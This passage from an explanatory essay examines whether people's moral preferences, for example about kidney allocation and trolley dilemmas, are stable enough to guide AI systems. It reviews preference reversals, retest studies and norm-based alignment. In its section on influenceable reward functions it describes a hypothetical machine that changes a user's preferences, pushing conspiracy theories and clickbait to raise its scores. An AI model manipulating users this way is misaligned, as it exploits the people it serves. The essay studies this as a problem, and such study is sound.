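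The economists David Grether and Plott tried to explain this result away. They tested 13 possible flaws in the psychologists' work, including the possibility that people behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists, but the reversals remained. Slovic also reports a study in which people adjusted pairs of options until both were equal in value, then chose between them in a later session. If people had fixed preferences and made random errors, they should have been equally likely to choose either option, but their choices were not random.

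Moral judgments shift in the same way. People favoured killing one person directly far more often in the matching task than when choosing. Noise alone cannot explain such results. A defender of fixed preferences can still say that people have a true ranking and that some questions distort their reports of it. In a later study of gambles, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced nearly two thirds of the reversals to people pricing the riskier bet too high relative to their own choices. But Slovic warns that this doesn't make the choice the true preference and the price the mistake. A designer who believes in a hidden true ranking would still need a reason to trust one form of question over another.

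The kidney retests used only pairwise comparisons, so they cannot show whether the form of the question shifts people's answers about kidneys.

There is some evidence that preferences settle with practice. Hoeffler and Ariely had 84 students get used to annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and the payment for listening. One group only read descriptions, and another also heard the noises. Two other groups chose between pairs of noises. In one of these groups, one option was plainly better, while the other group faced real trade-offs. Everyone then compared ten new noises with one another. The students who had faced real trade-offs developed stable preferences fastest. In two follow-up studies, making a choice and choosing repeatedly also increased stability.

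The trolley retest fits this pattern. The average correlation between rounds in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study rose from 0.66 for the first and second to 0.74 for the second and third. For the footbridge dilemma, it rose from 0.72 to 0.85. However, the later figures cover only people who kept coming back, and they may have remembered their answers. In the larger kidney study, people with stable answers came to rely on fewer features, while those with unstable answers and unstable models showed little sign of settling after hundreds of dilemmas.

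Practice with kidney dilemmas also gives respondents no feedback. They never find out how a transplant went, whereas the students who chose a noise then had to listen to it. Economists eventually eliminated the gambling reversals, but in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Those traders may have discovered what they really preferred, or they may just have learned that they lost money when they were inconsistent.

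Answers that become stable with practice also don't show that the preference existed beforehand. To test this, two groups could practise on different dilemmas, one with many cases about children and the other with many about waiting time, and then judge the same new cases. The groups should end up with similar answers if practice reveals an existing preference, but if practice creates one, they may settle on different answers and be equally sure of them.

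Incomplete preferences are the hardest to detect with forced choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments showing that some people have them, and the coin flips in the kidney surveys are consistent with this. A direct test would take two patients between whom a respondent wavers and improve the case for one of them. If the respondent gives each year of life a fixed weight of 0.1, five extra years would raise a tied patient's chance of being chosen from 50% to 62%. A respondent who cannot rank the patients should choose much as before. But telling 62% from 50% reliably would take roughly 130 answers, so researchers would have to pool many people, and a group with both kinds of respondent could give a result somewhere in between.

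More data on people's choices may not help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that choices alone cannot separate what people want from the errors they make. The absurd theory that people always try to get what they like least can fit the same choices as a sensible theory, and preferring simpler theories does not rule it out. To learn preferences from choices, researchers therefore also have to assume something about how people err.

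The evidence therefore suggests that noise does not fully explain the unstable answers, but some preferences may still be fixed. The same person may have a firm view when patients differ greatly, construct an answer on the spot when the patients are similar, and be unable to rank a few pairs at all.

### Can we trust a judgment that changes?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a different problem, which remains even if people do have fixed preferences. A diner can order pasta one day and pizza the next without making a mistake. But someone who calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday, having learned nothing new, seems to have made one, because incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. Without an independent way to tell which is right, the person has no good reason to trust either.

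The argument builds on the view, held by many philosophers, that we should distrust a judgment when someone equally competent disagrees with it. A person who changes their answer disagrees with themselves, and they can't dismiss their earlier self as less competent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that instability undermines trust in a judgment at least as much as disagreement between people does.

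Unstable judgments matter for ethics because philosophers often test moral theories against judgments about particular cases. They also threaten intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without any supporting argument. Intuitionists often reply that the process behind these judgments may be reliable even if nobody can explain why, but a process that produces opposite judgments about the same case on different days is not reliable. As a practical example, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a bioethicist who judges which of several COVID-19 patients should get the only ventilator. If the bioethicist would probably choose a different patient a few days later, it is hard to see what justifies acting on today's judgment.

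The retest figures give a minimum error rate. In the trolley study, an average of 14% of participants gave opposite verdicts on a dilemma a week apart. At least one verdict in each of these pairs must be wrong, so at least 7% of all the verdicts were wrong. Disagreement between people can give a much higher minimum. If one patient really has the better claim in the kidney dilemma that split people 53 to 47, at least 47% of the answers are wrong. The true error rate could be higher in both cases, because people can give the same wrong answer every time.

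The argument is also weaker for forced choices. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick A one day and B another without contradiction, because picking one doesn't imply that the other has a weaker claim. This reply works less well for the trolley study, where participants could answer "Neither".

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider several other replies. One is that almost half of their participants never reversed a judgment, so the typical judgment may be stable enough. They answer that judgments need to be more reliable when the stakes are higher. An aeroplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard, and choices about who lives are closer to the aeroplane. Another reply is that some of the changes may be measurement error that would not occur in real decisions. That is possible, but people who use the survey answers to guide real decisions would carry the error into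 them. A third is that experts may do better than the public, but the philosophers' verdicts depended on the order of the cases, so there is little reason to assume this.

They also accept that changing one's mind for a reason is welcome. Earlier experiments show that people sometimes give up a moral belief after hearing a good argument against it or noticing that it conflicts with a principle they hold. A respondent who does this becomes more trustworthy, even though the change counts as instability on a retest. The argument therefore applies only to arbitrary changes, and the trolley study found few signs that participants had changed their answers for reasons.

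### Which answer should guide the machine?

Keswani and colleagues make a similar distinction between legitimate and arbitrary changes. A machine should follow a change that comes from reflection or new values, and ignore one that comes from tiredness or a lapse of attention. They say the choice between following the earlier preference, the later one, an average or none of these depends on why the preference changed.

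Three imaginary respondents show why. Each faces the same dilemma in five sessions, choosing between Patient A, who would gain more years of life, and Patient B, who has more dependents.

- The tired respondent thinks dependents matter more and chooses B three times. In the last two sessions, they look only at years of life to save effort, and choose A.
- The learner also starts by choosing B three times. They then decide that it is unfair to penalise people without children, and choose A twice.
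- The torn respondent feels the pull of both claims, cannot rank them and chooses B, A, A, B and A.

| Rule for the machine | Tired: B, B, B, A, A | Learner: B, B, B, A, A | Torn: B, A, A, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the first answer | B, their considered view | B, a view they have given up | B, by accident |
| Follow the latest answer | A, a shortcut | A, their considered view | A, by accident |
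| Follow the most frequent answer | B, their considered view | B, a view they have given up | A, by one vote |
| Follow what they would endorse on reflection | B | A | Neither patient |

The tired respondent and the learner give exactly the same answers, so any rule that uses only the answers must classify them the same way and will be wrong about one of them. More sessions would help only if the two then answered differently, for example if the tired respondent took a break and went back to B.

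Averaging the fitted weights instead of counting answers can also give the machine a weight that the learner never held. If the learner gave each dependent a weight of 0.5 in three sessions and 0 in two, the machine would use the average, 0.3.

Only the reflective standard gets both the tired respondent and the learner right, but it doesn't explain how to find out what each person would endorse. A researcher could show people their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by and why. The tired respondent would probably recognise the shortcut, and the learner could explain the change. But the conversation may also create the view it is meant to uncover. Some of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees changed an opinion while explaining it, and nobody knows whether a different interviewer would have led them to a different view. Reflection does not always remove arbitrary influences either,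 since the philosophers who had to stop and consider both sides were just as sensitive to the order of the cases.

Time spent on an answer is a poor measure of reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models that assume people use their limited time and attention sensibly, and that give more weight to decisions made after longer thought. But in the kidney studies, people were more likely to change the answers they had given slowly. A model that gave answers more weight just because they were slow could rely most on the dilemmas where people wavered.

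A torn respondent may reach no answer even after reflection, and their choices between A and B cannot show what the machine should do instead.

### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the search for the right preference starts from a mistaken assumption. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment, which treats human values as preferences, represents them as a number to maximise and judges a machine by how well it satisfies them. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as fairness or health, so a ranking of two options leaves out what a machine would need to know to handle a new case.

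They propose modelling a decision in three stages. Someone deciding between two patients first evaluates them by separate standards, such as medical need, benefit and fairness. The person then weighs these standards against one another as far as possible, which may leave some patients unranked, and finally chooses. An answer could change at any stage. The person might reconsider how urgent a patient's need is, strike a different balance between need and benefit, or pick differently between patients they never ranked. A Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish between these changes.

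Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution when a person was missing information or had not thought things through. The machine would aim for what the person would want if they knew more and had thought harder. This works for someone whose view changes because they learn more, but not for every change of values. Someone who becomes a parent, for example, may start to give dependents more weight. The new view is not better informed about the patients, and the old one was not a mistake, so more information cannot settle which view the machine should follow.

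Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead aligning a machine with standards that suit its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A kidney allocation system would then follow agreed norms of fair allocation, even if many respondents leaned towards different patients on a given day. Survey answers could still serve as evidence about those norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people who rate chatbots' answers already work this way, because they judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they like it.

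They still consider preference learning reasonable for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, provided the task involves no sharp practical or moral dilemma. Choosing between two kidney patients is a narrow task but also a sharp moral dilemma, so their concession doesn't cover it.

Changing the target from preferences to norms does not remove the instability. People's judgments about what is fair also depend on how researchers ask the question, as the answers about age and equal treatment show, and a negotiated standard could depend on how the negotiators framed the issue. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the content of the norms to society, and describe their paper as a critical review and research agenda rather than a decisive argument. They say that when two options are incomparable, a good assistant should not pretend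 to know which is better, and should help the person decide. A hospital system could do this by referring the case to a doctor, but a car whose brakes have failed has no time to ask anyone.

### When the machine can change the person

A machine that learns from people may also influence them, which makes it riskier to follow their latest answers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. In their model, a person's current state of mind, θ, determines how they score each of the machine's actions, and those actions can change θ. If R is the score, three possible goals for the machine over H steps are:

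- initial preferences: maximise the sum of R(θ₀), the scores the person would give at the start
- real-time preferences: maximise the sum of R(θₜ), the scores they give at each step
- final preferences: maximise the sum of R(θ_H), the scores they would give at the end

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing one would turn him into someone who does. Bob scores the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. A machine that maximises real-time scores over three steps will show him conspiracy theories every time, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than zero. A machine that follows Bob's initial preferences avoids this. But if Bob already believed conspiracy theories when the machine learned his preferences, it would keep him believing them and pull him back if he began to doubt them.

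Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals and find a flaw in each.

| Preferences the machine should satisfy | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Initial | Can lock in views that the person would have outgrown |
| Real-time | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Ignores all earlier objections to the machine's influence |
| Those the person would have developed without the machine | Gives up on helping people develop better ones |
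| Real-time, with no influence on how they develop | May allow the machine to do almost nothing |
| Those of the next moment only | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One set singled out as correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Every set the person could come to hold, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

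The first, latest and reflective answers in the kidney example correspond roughly to initial, final and singled-out preferences, and have similar weaknesses. A one-off survey is unlikely to reshape anyone's values, although the false assessment from "expert psychologists" did shift people's choices about kidneys. A decision aid that recommends patients to the same doctor for years has far more opportunity to do so. If the doctor gradually came to agree with it, retraining it on the doctor's latest choices would make it look more accurate, whether the doctor had learned something from it or just grown tired of resisting it.

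Requiring approval under every set of preferences is the most cautious goal. For kidney allocation, the existing policy would replace inaction as the default, and the machine could depart from it only if the person would accept the change under both their earlier and later views. This would cover many easy dilemmas. In contested ones, where the person's views conflict, the existing policy would stay in force whether or not it was good.

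The deliberately simple examples prove that each goal can go wrong, but not how often it would with real people. The model also assumes that the researchers know how a person's preferences change and what inaction would mean. Carroll and colleagues argue that the first assumption strengthens their case, because choosing a goal remains difficult even with perfect knowledge. The second assumption is harder to defend in dilemmas about kidneys and crashes, where doing nothing also decides who dies. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without any theory of which preferences count when someone changes.

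### Informing a policy without dictating it

Most of these problems arise because a machine needs a definite answer for each case. Awad and colleagues defend a more modest use of surveys, in which policymakers learn what citizens think and then decide for themselves. They accept that their method and Bigman and Gray's may be measuring a single stable set of preferences, or different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". In either case, they argue, it is worth anticipating which deaths would offend the public enough to turn people against self-driving cars.

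A survey can do this without showing which of a person's answers is the true one. If people want a car to ignore gender under every wording, an official can rely on that result even if some individuals waver. If the majority view on age changes with how equal treatment is described, the official learns that the public has no settled view and that a rule based on any one wording could meet resistance. The same contradiction would be a serious defect in data for training a machine. Awad and colleagues treat the mismatch between users' choices and their slider settings on social status as a reason to watch for similar gaps on features that might enter policy debates.

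This defence applies only to surveys that someone interprets before acting on them. Once officials turn the answers into weights for ranking patients, as they have with donor lungs in the United States, the answers help determine who receives an organ, and the weights don't show how firmly people held their views. The kidney exchange algorithm by Freedman and colleagues is an intermediate case because it uses the public's answers only to break ties. An unstable answer can therefore change who receives a kidney but cannot reduce the number of people who receive one.
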